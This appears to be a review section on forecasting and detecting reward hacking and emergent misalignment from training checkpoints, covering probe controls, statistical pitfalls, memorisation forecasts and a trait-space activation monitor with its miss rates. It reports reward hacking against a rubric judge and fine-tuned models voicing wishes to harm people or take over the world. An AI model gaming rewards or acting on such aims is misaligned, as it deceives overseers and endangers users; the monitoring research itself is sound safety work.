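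The third source is a late checkpoint of the same run, which makes the labels easy to get but rules out a forecast. Beigi and colleagues used step 200 because it had the most examples with high and low scores.

Using later checkpoints in this way can produce a trend even when the model's activations change at random. Suppose a model's average activation drifts at random, with each step independent of the last, and a researcher defines the direction as the final position minus the starting position. On average, the projection onto that direction at step *t* is the fraction *t*/*T* of its final value. A quarter of the way through training, the average score has covered a quarter of the distance, even though nobody could have predicted where the drift would end. Beigi and colleagues' directions are less exposed to this problem because they contrast different examples at the same checkpoint,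 but they still depend on distinctions the model made after it had learned to hack.

Smaller choices can also let in information from the future. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI ranked the features in their autoencoder by how much each had increased in nine models that were already misaligned, so the feature they found could serve as a warning only in later runs. Scaling the data can also let in such information. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026), which predicts memorisation from one checkpoint at a time, calculates the scaling of its features only from the examples used for fitting.

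### When a behaviour begins

Lead time is the onset step minus the alarm step, so it depends on two thresholds. Beigi and colleagues defined the onset of sustained hacking as the first checkpoint where at least 25% of solutions were hacks in two evaluations in a row. This happened around step 164. Their prompted self-assessment score passed the alarm threshold of 0.35 at about step 124, giving a lead time of about 40 steps.

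Poorly chosen thresholds can produce a lead even when the signal contains no information beyond the behaviour itself. Suppose the signal and the behaviour are the same number, rising steadily from 0 to 1 over 200 steps. If the alarm threshold is 0.10 and the onset threshold is 0.25, the alarm comes at step 20 and the onset at step 50, a lead of 30 steps. This doesn't explain Beigi and colleagues' result. Their score levelled off near 0.77 and the hacking rate near 0.65, so the alarm required the score to reach 45% of its eventual level, while the onset required the hacking rate to reach only 38% of its own. They also report that the order stayed the same at nearby thresholds.

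Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much the onset depends on the thresholds. They trained a small model with rewards from an AI judge that scores answers against a rubric, a written list of criteria. They added a bonus of 0.5 to the judge's clean score when an answer had a feature unrelated to quality, such as self-praise. Because they had planted this flaw, they could track it at each step with two measures: the average gap between the full reward and the clean score, and the percentage of top-scoring answers that had the feature.

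They smoothed both measures over five steps and combined three thresholds for the gap (0.08, 0.10 and 0.12) with four for the percentage (15, 20, 25 and 30). For each of the 12 pairs, they recorded the first step at which both measures passed. The most frequent of these 12 steps became the reference onset, and the earliest and latest became an interval around it. Hacking appeared in six of their eight runs:

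| Training task | Feature that earned the bonus | Reference onset | Interval | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 14 |
| Following instructions | certain words | 116 | 115–161 | 46 |
| Following instructions | format | 301 | 301–443 | 142 |
| Health questions | certain words | 91 | 91–95 | 4 |
| Health questions | tone | 68 | 68–79 | 11 |
| Health questions | self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 6 |

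The choice of thresholds hardly matters in four runs, but in the format run it determines whether an alarm counts as early or late. An alarm at step 350 would come 49 steps after the reference onset but 93 steps before the latest one. The researchers therefore also measured how far each detector's alarm fell outside the interval, and counted any alarm inside it as having no error.

To check the labels, five of the researchers rated 120 answers from before, around and after the onset in four of the runs, without knowing the training step or the reward. They marked the trick as absent, emerging or dominant. All five agreed on 85 answers, and Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.897. This shows that people can recognise the tricks consistently, although the judges were the study's own authors. It doesn't show that any particular step is the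 true onset, and in a gradual change there may not be one. The researchers tested their detectors only on the six runs with hacking, although the two runs without it could have provided some evidence on false alarms.

### Why runs are the sample size

Successive checkpoints of a run are nearly identical, so treating them as independent cases is a mistake called pseudoreplication. To avoid it, *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends summarising each run by one number and calculating statistics over those numbers. A study that needs the individual checkpoints can keep them, as long as its error bars reflect the number of runs. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) does this by treating the checkpoints of a run as repeated measurements.

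A standard formula gives the effective number of cases when *n* checkpoints come in groups of *m* per run and any two checkpoints from the same run have a correlation of ρ:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

Nghiem and colleagues tested their monitor on 468 checkpoints from 36 runs, or 13 per run. If the correlation ρ between checkpoints from the same run were 0.9, those checkpoints would give about as much information as 40 independent ones. They calculated their confidence intervals by resampling runs, which makes the intervals much wider. They estimated that training loss misses 47% of dangerous checkpoints, with an interval of 32 to 66%. Treating the 217 dangerous checkpoints as independent would have given an interval of about 40 to 54%.

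The number of runs also limits what anyone can claim about false alarms. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) calculates how many times a developer must repeat a training recipe to show that it rarely fails. A developer needs 22 runs without a failure to conclude, with 90% confidence, that the failure rate is at most 10%, because 0.9²² is just under 0.1. Nghiem and colleagues' monitor raised no alarms in the 12 test runs that stayed safe, which by the same calculation is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 17% per run. All 12 used the same dataset, so the real uncertainty is greater.

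Few laboratories can afford to pretrain a large model dozens of times. The best public substitute is a set of 50 pretraining runs of small models. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) completed the set by adding 45 runs to five existing ones. It covers five model sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds per size and 154 checkpoints per run. The seed changes both the starting weights and the order and grouping of the training data.

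Runs with different seeds had similar average accuracy but often answered individual questions differently. On multiple-choice questions, agreement between seeds settled at a kappa of about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. A forecast of which questions one run will get right may therefore fail for another run with the same recipe.

Only two of the 50 runs went clearly wrong, both at the largest size. Van der Wal and colleagues summarised each checkpoint by statistics of its weights, sorted the checkpoints into five states, and found that only these two runs ever returned to an earlier state. Such a return might be a warning sign, but two failures are too few to establish that. A score unrelated to failure would still rank both bad runs above the other eight of that size 1 time in 45. The sorting also used complete runs, so it describes the failures after the fact. Models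 this small can't do much of what safety researchers worry about, so the collection can only be used to study simpler behaviours.

### Controls, and a case in which they failed

A flexible probe can learn a task by itself, whatever the activations contain. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this for probes that read grammar. They gave every word a random label, the same wherever the word appeared, and trained a second probe to predict it. Because the labels are arbitrary, only the probe itself can learn them. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

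selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A probe that scores 97% on the real task and 92% on the control has a selectivity of only 5 points. One that scores 96% and 70% is slightly less accurate but gives much better evidence about the model. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than probes with hidden layers at similar accuracy. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) objects that such a control is unlike real language because it gives "love" one fixed label, although the word can be a noun or a verb. A probe therefore does best on the control by simply memorising labels.

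Later researchers shuffled the real labels instead, which meant deciding which labels to swap with each other. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), a probe could have succeeded just by recognising how far along the model was in its reasoning. The researchers therefore shuffled labels only among cases at the same position, and the real probes still beat the controls by 0.26 to 0.28 AUROC on average. A study of checkpoints can similarly shuffle outcomes among runs at the same training step. Every checkpoint of a run must also keep the same shuffled label, much as *Refit the Probe* (2026) moves the labels of whole sequences together. Otherwise, similar neighbouring checkpoints could get different labels, which would make the control too easy to beat.

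As a different control, Nghiem and colleagues replaced the probe's seven trait directions with directions for seven unrelated traits, such as humour and formality, or with seven random directions. The original traits missed 1.8% of dangerous checkpoints, the unrelated traits 36.9%, and the random directions 43.9%. This supports their choice of traits. However, the random directions still caught more than half of the dangerous checkpoints, so catching many of them is not in itself evidence that a probe measures anything related to misalignment.

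Even sensible controls can fail. In *Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information*, Liang, Yue and colleagues (2026) studied image-recognition models that decide for each image how to weight, select or skip their own parts. Other researchers had found that these routing signals help a probe predict whether the model's answer is right, and had concluded that the signals contain information missing from the model's output. Liang and colleagues built a test in which the signals could not contain any such information, by keeping the real outputs and routing signals but replacing each "right" or "wrong" label with a random draw that depended only on the model's confidence.

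A probe with one hidden layer still seemed to benefit from the routing signals in 308 of 600 comparisons, a false-alarm rate of 51.3%. Across four ways of describing the output, the rate was 27.5% (528 of 1,920). Comparing real with shuffled routing signals should have exposed the problem, but it still produced false alarms in about 16% of cases. Linear probes produced no false alarms in the main comparison.

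The false alarms occurred because the software kept the version of each probe with the best accuracy on held-out data, while the researchers scored probes by log loss, which also depends on how good the predicted probabilities are. To isolate the effect, the researchers trained every probe for 100 epochs and compared the best version by each measure. For the probe that saw only confidence, accuracy was best at epoch 18 on average and log loss at epoch 56. For the probe with routing signals, the two epochs were much closer, at 37 and 42. The routing probe therefore looked better mainly because selecting by accuracy had kept too early a version of the confidence-only probe. When the researchers selected by log loss instead, all 528 false alarms disappeared.

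The audit covered only image models, but a comparison of early and final activations could go wrong in the same way if the two need different amounts of probe training. Linear probes avoid this fault but can miss nonlinear relationships. For example, a confidence score might take the values −1, 0 and 1, with the model right 73% of the time at either extreme and 50% at 0. A linear probe can't use this score, because accuracy falls and then rises as the score increases. Adding the square of the score improves the prediction, although the square contains no new information.

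The repaired test could miss a small but real signal. Liang and colleagues planted one of about 0.005 nats (0.007 bits) in two settings, and the test detected it in none of the 20 trials in each. A different test detected it in 11 of 20 trials in one setting and 10 of 20 in the other. This test compared the real routing signals with versions reassigned between images in a way that roughly preserved their relationship to the output. A study that finds no advantage for early activations would therefore need to plant an advantage of realistic size and check that its method can detect it.

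## Evidence from the public checkpoints of pretraining runs

Pretraining gives researchers the most checkpoints, because several open model families come with dozens or hundreds of them. Most studies use them to track what a probe can detect as training goes on, or to test a probe trained on an earlier checkpoint on a later one. Very few test a forecast, and the clearest forecast uses the model's output instead of its activations.

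### Probe accuracy levels off early

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Probing Across Time*, pretrained RoBERTa, a model that fills in missing words, for a million steps and examined about 62 checkpoints. Linear probes for grammatical properties, such as parts of speech, made 97% of their total improvement in the first 20% of training. Facts and common sense, tested with fill-in-the-blank questions rather than probes on activations, took longer. On most of these tests, the model needed more than half of training to come within 3% of its best score. Many reasoning skills never developed. On a test of negation and antonyms, the score rose quickly, fell for the rest of the first half of training, and rose again towards the end, so an early result would have depended heavily on which checkpoint was tested.

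The rise can come much earlier still. In *Subspace Chronicles*, Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues (2023) fitted probes for nine language tasks on 290 checkpoints of BERT, a similar model, trained with five seeds for two million steps. Scores rose steeply between steps 1,000 and 10,000, within the first 0.5% of training, and slowly after that. A few tasks, such as recognising names, kept improving after step 100,000.

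Part of this early success has little to do with what the model has learned. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, refitted four linear probes at 37 checkpoints from the first 36,000 steps of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. Each probe had to tell apart pairs of nearly identical sentences. The study also trained a simple classifier that sees only which words a sentence contains and never touches the model:

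| What differs between the two sentences | Accuracy from the words alone | First step with probe accuracy of 0.70 | Probe accuracy at step 36,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| one morally loaded word ("betrayed" or "greeted") | 0.86 | 1,000 | 0.960 |
| one positive or negative adjective | 0.80 | 2,000 | 0.976 |
| moral meaning that depends on context | 0.63 | 5,000 | 0.769 |
| grammatical correctness | 0.59 | 6,000 | 0.774 |

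The more easily a task could be solved from its words alone, the earlier the probes succeeded on it, so an early onset may mean only that the task is easy. To show that the model also represents moral meaning, Reblitz-Richardson used sentences in which the same act is kind or cruel depending on its purpose, such as lying to protect a brother or to humiliate him. A probe was trained on three types of sentence and tested on a fourth that shares almost none of the words that reveal the answer. It scored 0.848 on the finished model, compared with 0.598 for the word classifier. During the early run, the probe's score on this test reached about 0.82 by step 9,000 and stayed there.

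In an exploratory LessWrong post, Maruyama and Pace followed 39 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, from random weights to the finished chat model. At each checkpoint, they computed a direction by subtracting the mean activation on harmless requests from the mean on harmful ones. These directions separated the two sets of requests with an AUROC of about 0.9 or more even at the very first checkpoints, before the model had learned anything about harm. This was possible because the two sets use different words, and layers with random weights preserve that difference.

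When a language model reworded the test requests, early AUROC dropped to between 0.6 and 0.8 and then rose with training. The cleanest test used harmless requests made by editing harmful ones while keeping their structure. On these, the untrained model scored between 0.5 and 0.7, and scores rose more steadily with training. Early scores were high again when the harmless versions were also phrased differently, because the phrasing then distinguished them from the harmful ones.

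Comparing early and final probes requires test cases matched this closely. Otherwise both probes could succeed by detecting vocabulary, and the early checkpoint would look as informative as the final one for a reason unrelated to training.

### What changes after accuracy levels off

A model can keep changing after a probe's accuracy levels off. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues also measured codelength, the number of bits needed to send the correct labels to someone who already has the activations. The count includes the bits that describe the probe, so a simple probe gets a shorter codelength than a complex one with the same accuracy. For parts of speech, codelength kept falling after the probe's score had levelled off, which means the information became easier to extract.

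Another comparison measured the angle between the probes' directions, where 90 degrees means they have nothing in common. Probes taken at the same step from runs with different seeds were more than 80 degrees apart. In two sets of runs that began from the same random weights but saw slightly different data, the probes were only about 60 degrees apart. This supports the earlier concern that directions do not carry over between pretraining runs with different seeds.

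Reblitz-Richardson proposed a different measure, called fragility. The procedure adds random noise to the activations and finds the smallest amount that makes the probe fail:

σ* = the smallest σ at which the probe's accuracy falls below 0.6.

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, tried at seven levels from 0.1 to 100, and 0.5 would be guessing. A low σ* means that the representation is fragile. For the probe on morally loaded words, averaged over all 16 layers, accuracy stayed flat while this critical noise fell to a quarter of its peak:

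| Training step | Probe accuracy | Critical noise σ* |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.731 | 9.1 |
| 4,000 | 0.942 | 18.3 |
| 10,000 | 0.946 | 18.4 |
| 20,000 | 0.948 | 10.6 |
| 36,000 | 0.953 | 4.7 |

Most of the decline in critical noise comes from the activations shrinking, rather than from the model's representation of moral words becoming more fragile. Suppose a probe separates two groups of activations centred on −1 and +1. If every activation shrinks by half, the centres move to −0.5 and +0.5, and half as much noise is enough to mix the groups up, although their relative positions are the same. The study corrected for this by rescaling each layer's activations to a standard size at each checkpoint. The corrected critical noise hardly changed between step 4,000 (13.8) and step 36,000 (15.0).

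Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the correction matters for comparing layers, but that the raw measure is safe for comparing checkpoints at one layer. The results seem to conflict with the second claim. Raw critical noise fell in the early, middle and late layers while the corrected average stayed flat, so the size of the activations within a layer must have changed during training. Maruyama and Pace also found such changes in Olmo 3, where mean activations grew at first and then shrank for most of pretraining. Comparisons between checkpoints should therefore use the corrected measure.

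One difference did appear in the corrected measure but not in accuracy. Three copies of the step-1,000 model were trained further, one on fables, one on repeated statements such as "Stealing is wrong", and one on Darwin's prose. Probe accuracy ended between 0.74 and 0.75 in all three. The copy trained on repeated statements had a corrected critical noise of 1.37, compared with 1.75 and 1.87 for the others. The difference between the repeated-statements and fables copies was only just distinguishable from zero, with a 95% interval of 0.01 to 0.91.

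Codelength and fragility could plausibly help predict a model's final behaviour early in training, because they still vary when accuracy has reached its ceiling. But neither study measured any later behaviour, so it is unknown whether a fragile representation at step 10,000 predicts anything about the finished model.

### Early probes on later activations

The in-training probes of Liu and colleagues predict whether a checkpoint answers test questions correctly. For each question, the researchers had a pretraining checkpoint write eight answers and used the share of correct ones as the label. If six were correct, the probe should output 0.75. The questions came from six standard tests of general knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and programming. To calculate AUROC, the researchers counted a question as positive if at least half of its answers were correct.

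They compared four ways of predicting the label:

- **Loss fit.** A regression on the model's loss for the question, without using activations.
- **Linear probe.** One linear regression for each layer, with the predictions averaged.
- **LoRA probe.** Small trainable matrices added to the model's frozen weights, which turn the whole model into a predictor of its own success. (LoRA stands for low-rank adaptation, a cheap method of fine-tuning.)
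- **Submodel probe.** A small transformer that runs alongside the model and takes in its activations layer by layer.

The submodel probe's state at layer *k* is

Z_k = Decoder_k(Z_(k−1) + W_k · H_k),

where H_k is the model's activations at that layer, W_k is a trained matrix that shrinks them to the probe's size, and Z_(k−1) is the probe's own state one layer earlier. The state at the last token of the question then gives a number between 0 and 1.

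At step 800,000 of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the average AUROC was 0.580 for the loss fit, 0.581 for the linear probe, 0.676 for the LoRA probe and 0.789 for the submodel probe. Liu and colleagues infer from the poor linear result that success is encoded in a highly nonlinear way. That may be right, but their linear probe averaged over all layers, and a single well-chosen layer would have been a stronger baseline. The signal also lies deeper than the first few layers. A submodel probe limited to the first 8 of 32 layers scored 0.701, and one limited to the first 16 scored 0.773.

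The submodel probe largely kept its performance on later checkpoints, while the LoRA probe's performance declined. Fitting the submodel probe at step 800,000 instead of step 200,000 raised its AUROC on the last checkpoint only from 0.751 to 0.773. The researchers attribute the LoRA probe's decline to its corrections being suited to particular weights, which then drift, while activations change more smoothly. Every probe used the later checkpoint's activations, so these results are not forecasts.

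For Apertus 8B, another open model, the researchers also fitted a new probe on the last checkpoint, which shows how much worse an old probe performs there. The probe from step 400,000 had an AUROC of 0.743 at the end of training, and the new probe had 0.786. The old probe's estimates of the success rate worsened more than its ranking. The mean squared error of those estimates grew from 0.080 at step 400,000 to 0.138 on the last checkpoint, where the new probe's error was 0.109. A developer could still use the old probe to tell easy questions from hard ones, but should not trust its estimated success rates.

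After pretraining, probes fitted on earlier checkpoints did slightly better on the final model than the probe fitted on the final model itself. For the chat version of Olmo 3, probes from three earlier checkpoints scored 0.742, 0.751 and 0.745, while the final model's probe scored 0.729. For the version that reasons at length, five earlier probes scored 0.786 to 0.794 and the final one scored 0.778. This is the closest the study comes to showing an advantage for early checkpoints, but the advantage is only in where to fit the probe, because every probe was applied to the final model's activations. The gaps are also small, the study gives no error bars, and three of the tests have fewer than 100 questions.

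An old probe might keep working simply because a question that is hard for a model at step 200,000 is usually still hard at step 1,400,000. A probe that had learned to recognise hard questions would do well on every checkpoint, even if it picked up almost nothing about the state of the model. One of the study's own experiments points to this explanation. Liu and colleagues added random noise to the weights of the step-800,000 model. At the higher noise level, the model's success rate fell from 49.8% to 29.2%, but the probe's estimate fell only from 51.6% to 45.6%. They see this as evidence that the probe can warn of serious damage. The estimate did respond to the damage, but it missed more than two-thirds of the drop. A baseline that predicts success from the question's text alone would show how much of the AUROC comes from difficulty, but the study does not include one.

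The same data could support a real forecast, because they include the activations at step 200,000 and the last checkpoint's answers to the same test questions. Researchers could test whether the early activations predict those answers, then repeat the test with the last checkpoint's activations to compare the two on individual questions. The results would still cover only one training run.

How well a probe keeps working as training continues also depends on which token positions it reads. *Represented but misread* (2026) moved probes for the authorship of a text between the base and post-trained versions of several open models. When the probes read the tokens of the text itself, the move lowered d′, the distance between two groups in standard deviations, by at most 0.15 on average at any depth. At the last position, where the model prepares its answer, the probes transferred only partly,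 and for one model and one set of texts hardly at all. Probes meant to predict behaviour often read this last position, so they may need refitting more often than probes of what a text contains.

### Early directions in the finished model

Researchers can also test an early direction by checking whether the finished model responds to it. Maruyama and Pace first checked whether their harmfulness directions still separated the two kinds of request at other checkpoints. Directions from steps 1,000 and 10,000 worked throughout pretraining but much less well in the post-trained models. Directions from about step 80,000 onwards worked in both. This check used the original requests, which can be separated by vocabulary alone, so it is weak evidence that the directions represent harm itself.

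Their steering test is more informative. Steering means adding a direction to a model's activations while it runs. The researchers used directions from different checkpoints to try to make the finished chat model refuse more or fewer requests. Without steering, it refused about 32% of a mix of harmful and harmless requests. Directions from the earliest checkpoints were so large that they made its answers incoherent, and when the researchers scaled them down, they did not reliably control refusals. Directions from about step 100,000 onward had modest, predictable effects, and those from the post-trained checkpoints were far more effective.

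Pushing towards harmfulness could raise refusals to nearly 100%, but pushing away from it lowered them only slightly. The researchers note that refusal is an imperfect stand-in for harmfulness, because a model can represent the two separately.

The earliest directions had an AUROC of about 0.9 on their own checkpoints but no usable meaning for the finished model. A high score at an early checkpoint is therefore a poor predictor of whether the direction will matter later. No one could have run the same analysis during training, because the researchers read every checkpoint at layer 15, which they chose because it gave the best AUROC in the finished chat model.

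### Correct answers behind wrong outputs

Probes might have an advantage over behavioural tests if they can detect information that a model's output does not show. Ravulapalli and Chadha looked for such information with the name-and-task prompts described earlier, a test known as binding. The main version pairs six names with six tasks, then adds some distracting words before asking for the task that belongs to one of the names. Guessing among the six tasks gives an accuracy of about 0.17.

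They refitted a probe in a fixed middle layer of Pythia models at successive pretraining checkpoints. Its accuracy rose during training for the models with 1, 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters and ended between 0.65 and 0.71. In the models with 160 and 410 million parameters, it never got far from guessing. In another set of tests on the 1.4-billion-parameter model, which used the best layer at each checkpoint, they counted how often the probe was right when the model's answer was wrong:

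| Training step | Wrong answers out of 400 | Probe correct on these |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 330 | 75 (23%) |
| 8,000 | 321 | 74 (23%) |
| 32,000 | 306 | 156 (51%) |
| 143,000 | 272 | 225 (83%) |

For this task, the gap between what a probe could read and what the model answered was widest at the end of training, and the late checkpoint was by far the more useful one to probe.

A probe can find the correct answer when the model outputs the wrong one, even if no information is lost on the way to the output. Ravulapalli and Chadha give the example of a hypothetical model that chooses between options A and B. It always gives A a score of 0, and it gives B a score of −1 when B is correct and −2 when A is correct. The model always chooses A because A's score is higher, so it is wrong whenever B is correct. A probe can be right on every one of these errors, but B's score also shows which option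 is correct.

A test for a real loss compared a classifier trained on the final activations with one trained on the model's scores for all 25 possible tasks. On the wrong answers at the last checkpoint, the two did about equally well, with a difference in log loss of −0.007 (interval −0.179 to 0.162). Outperforming the model's chosen answer therefore does not show that a probe outperforms the model's full output. The test was small, with 193 wrong answers and 20 training examples per task, so it could have missed a modest advantage.

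A second version of the experiment, written separately and run on every public checkpoint of the same model, tested whether probe accuracy rises before the model's own accuracy. Probe accuracy rose from 0.261 to 0.972, while the model's own accuracy reached only 0.610. The model's rise was estimated to come after about 15% more training steps than the probe's, but the interval runs from 21% fewer to 63% more. The probe was also already above chance at the first checkpoint, so the true start of its rise is unknown. These results are evidence that the gap between the two accuracies grew, but they don't support a lead time for the probe.

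To correct the model, the researchers then pushed its activations away from its own answer and towards the probe's whenever the two answers differed. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, this fixed 1.9% of failures at the start of the series and 66.8% at the end. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the share rose from 15.8% to 51.1%. The intervention can also make correct answers wrong. At step 8,000, it lowered the smaller model's overall accuracy from 25.5% to 23.8%. At the last step, it raised accuracy from 32.3% to 75.3%.

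The repairs might have increased because the probe got better at finding the right answer or because the model became easier to steer. A comparison of three targets at equal strength helps to separate these explanations. The figures are for the smaller model:

| Training step | Failures | Repaired, steering to the correct answer | Repaired, steering to the probe's answer | Repaired, random direction |
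|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 324 | 9 (3%) | 3 (1%) | 5 (2%) |
| 8,000 | 298 | 239 (80%) | 56 (19%) | 12 (4%) |
| 143,000 | 271 | 241 (89%) | 174 (64%) | 21 (8%) |

By step 8,000 the model already responded well to steering toward the correct answer, so most of the later improvement probably came from better targets. The researchers are more cautious because their saved totals do not record which failures had a correct target. In the larger model, steering toward the correct answer also became much more effective over the same period, rising from 46% to 87%, so better targets and a stronger response to steering could both have contributed.

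Later training could improve or worsen the result. Supervised fine-tuning of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 cut wrong answers from 194 to 58 out of 400 and raised probe accuracy from 0.787 to 0.953. Reinforcement learning on code lowered Olmo 3's accuracy with ten names from 0.590 to 0.510 over 2,400 steps. The same training made the frozen probe described earlier go out of date. A reading at the end of pretraining would have been too pessimistic about the finished OLMo 2 and too optimistic about the finished Olmo 3.

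Ravulapalli and Chadha acknowledge that they tested only one training run per model, that the code for their OLMo 2 pretraining rows is missing, and that they have no evidence linking binding errors to the coding-agent failures that prompted the research. The method also works mainly for facts stated in the prompt. In a puzzle about objects moving between boxes, probes recovered the starting arrangement 54 to 87% of the time but the final one at most 29%. For values computed by real programs, they did no better than guessing among the values in view. The exception was a simpler task, following one variable through a Python program. There, a probe found the right value in six models when the model's answer was wrong, but it never did better than the models' own output scores.

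### Forecasting which texts a model will memorise

The memorisation study by Biderman and colleagues is the one real forecast in this group. Its two measures are precision, the share of texts flagged early that the finished model did memorise, and recall, the share of texts memorised in the end that the early checkpoint had flagged. The results for the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia closely match those for the larger model described earlier:

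| Training completed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | 0.919 | 0.513 |
| 30% | 0.913 | 0.587 |
| 45% | 0.910 | 0.658 |
| 58% | 0.910 | 0.721 |
| 72% | 0.915 | 0.816 |
| 86% | 0.945 | 0.918 |

Recall matters more to a developer who wants to keep private data out of a model, because each miss is a text that the finished model could leak after the developer has paid for the full training run. The researchers considered only texts that the model had already seen by the earliest checkpoint, so the low early recall wasn't due to texts it had yet to see. The model had seen but could not yet reproduce nearly half of the texts it would memorise.

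Biderman and colleagues also tried to predict the 12-billion-parameter model from smaller finished ones. The 1.4-billion-parameter model reached a recall of only 0.554, and the 6.9-billion-parameter model reached 0.795. By the paper's formula, training compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so a full run of the 6.9-billion-parameter model takes about as much compute as 58% of the larger run. The larger model's own checkpoint at that point had a recall of 0.711. The finished smaller model therefore seems to have been the better predictor, although the two figures may not cover the same texts. They describe their results as largely negative for both methods and do not recommend using small models for this purpose.

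Their strict definition of memorisation makes early checkpoints look less informative than they are, because 31 correct tokens out of 32 count the same as none. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* counted each correct token instead. By step 10,000, about 7% of the way through training, Pythia already produced more than 80% of the tokens in the texts it would memorise, almost twice the share for comparison texts. The paper gives no precision or recall for this count, so the difference between group averages doesn't show how well the count predicts whether a particular text will be memorised.

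## Evidence from fine-tuning runs that make models misaligned

Fine-tuning runs are much shorter than pretraining runs, so researchers can repeat them dozens of times and compare the runs that go wrong with those that don't. Many of these experiments study emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow, flawed data makes a model behave harmfully on unrelated topics. The best activation monitor detects misaligned checkpoints very accurately, but rarely before the behaviour appears. Researchers have also forecast the behaviour earlier, in several cases using the training data or the model's answers instead of its activations.

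### How researchers score emergent misalignment

Jan Betley and colleagues first reported this kind of misalignment in 2025, after fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples of insecure code. The model's answers on subjects unrelated to code then expressed a willingness to harm people and a wish to take over the world. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI later produced the same effect with bad advice on health, law and other subjects. One of their models, trained on incorrect car maintenance advice, suggested robbing a bank and running a Ponzi scheme when asked for quick ways to make money.

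Nghiem and colleagues score each checkpoint by having it answer 72 open-ended questions once each. GPT-4o grades every answer from 0 to 100, first for alignment and then for coherence. The researchers discard refusals, unrelated code and answers with a coherence score below 50, and then calculate

misalignment rate = answers with an alignment score below 30 / answers that remain.

If 64 answers remain and 5 of them score below 30, the rate is 7.8%, which is above the 6% threshold for a dangerous checkpoint. When Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the same answers, it put the final checkpoints of all 36 test runs on the same side of the threshold as the original judge had.

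The small number of questions is a bigger problem. With 72 usable answers, a model with a true rate of 8% would score below the 6% threshold in about 31% of tests. The step at which a run first crosses the threshold therefore depends partly on chance, and so does any lead time measured from it.

Other studies use different tests, so their rates aren't comparable. Wang and colleagues used 44 questions and a stricter grader. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* used 240 unfinished sentences and counted a model as misaligned only if it scored significantly worse than a copy trained on secure code. This control matters because any fine-tuning can weaken alignment somewhat. By this standard, insecure code made only 2 of 12 open models misaligned with both random seeds, and both models had more than 200 billion parameters. Smaller models can still become misaligned from other data. Nghiem and colleagues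 tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In three of them, insecure code almost never caused a dangerous checkpoint, but harmful advice did.

### Trait-space monitoring, step by step

Nghiem and colleagues begin with the seven trait directions described earlier, computed once from the starting model. They read activations at the layer where adding these directions changed the model's answers most without making them incoherent. Every 10 training steps, they run 115 neutral prompts through the current checkpoint and average the activations at the last token. For each trait direction *d*, the score is

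Δs = (h_k − h_0) · d / |h_0|,

where h_k is the average at checkpoint *k* and h_0 is the average in the starting model. In the earlier two-activation example, *d* was (0.6, 0.8). If the average moves from (2, 1) to (4, 2), the change is (2, 1) and its projection is 2.0. Dividing by the length of the starting average, 2.24, gives a score of 0.89. This division makes models comparable, because the size of their activations differs by a factor of up to 80.

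A regressor then turns the seven scores into a predicted misalignment rate, and the monitor raises an alarm if the prediction exceeds 6%. Nghiem and colleagues fitted a separate regressor for each model on runs with four datasets: insecure code, a mostly harmless mixture that included some answers to harmful requests, bad medical advice, and school mathematics. The three test datasets were risky financial advice, subtle misinformation, and number sequences with negative associations. The number sequences did not misalign these models.

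Everything the monitor needs is available before a new run begins. But it reads activations and predicts behaviour at the same checkpoint, so *t* = *u*, and its accuracy measures detection rather than forecasting. In the table, misses are the share of the 217 dangerous test checkpoints that raised no alarm, and false alarms are the share of the 251 safe ones that did:

| Signal | Regressor | Misses | False alarms | AUROC |
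|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven traits | random forest | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.989 |
| Seven traits | boosted trees | 2.3% | 11.6% | 0.983 |
| Seven traits | linear (ridge) | 16.6% | 21.1% | 0.936 |
| One "evil persona" direction | linear (ridge) | 3.7% | 25.5% | 0.939 |
| Change in the fine-tuned weights, by layer | linear (ridge) | 17.1% | 10.8% | 0.937 |
| Seven main directions of change in activations | linear (ridge) | 18.0% | 2.0% | 0.957 |
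| Sparse autoencoder features | linear (ridge) | 31.8% | 19.9% | 0.873 |
| Training loss | random forest | 47.0% | 15.9% | 0.763 |

The seven traits clearly beat the alternatives, but the headline figures also depend on the random forest, which averages many decision trees. With boosted trees, the false-alarm rate is almost six times as high. This large difference was hard to predict from balanced accuracy on the calibration data, which was similar across the regressors, at 70.5 to 71.7%. The autoencoder comparison is a weak test of that method, because the researchers gave each autoencoder only 256 features and trained it on a small sample of activations.

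The monitor needs earlier examples of dangerous runs. When Nghiem and colleagues left medical advice out of the calibration data, the monitor missed 85% of the dangerous medical checkpoints for Llama and all of them for Qwen and Gemma. But the examples don't have to cover the same topic. When the calibration data had no harmful advice but included stories endorsing reckless sports, the monitor missed 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints in advice runs. Removing the sports stories too left three dangerous calibration checkpoints for Llama and none for Qwen or Gemma, and the monitor missed 68.0%.

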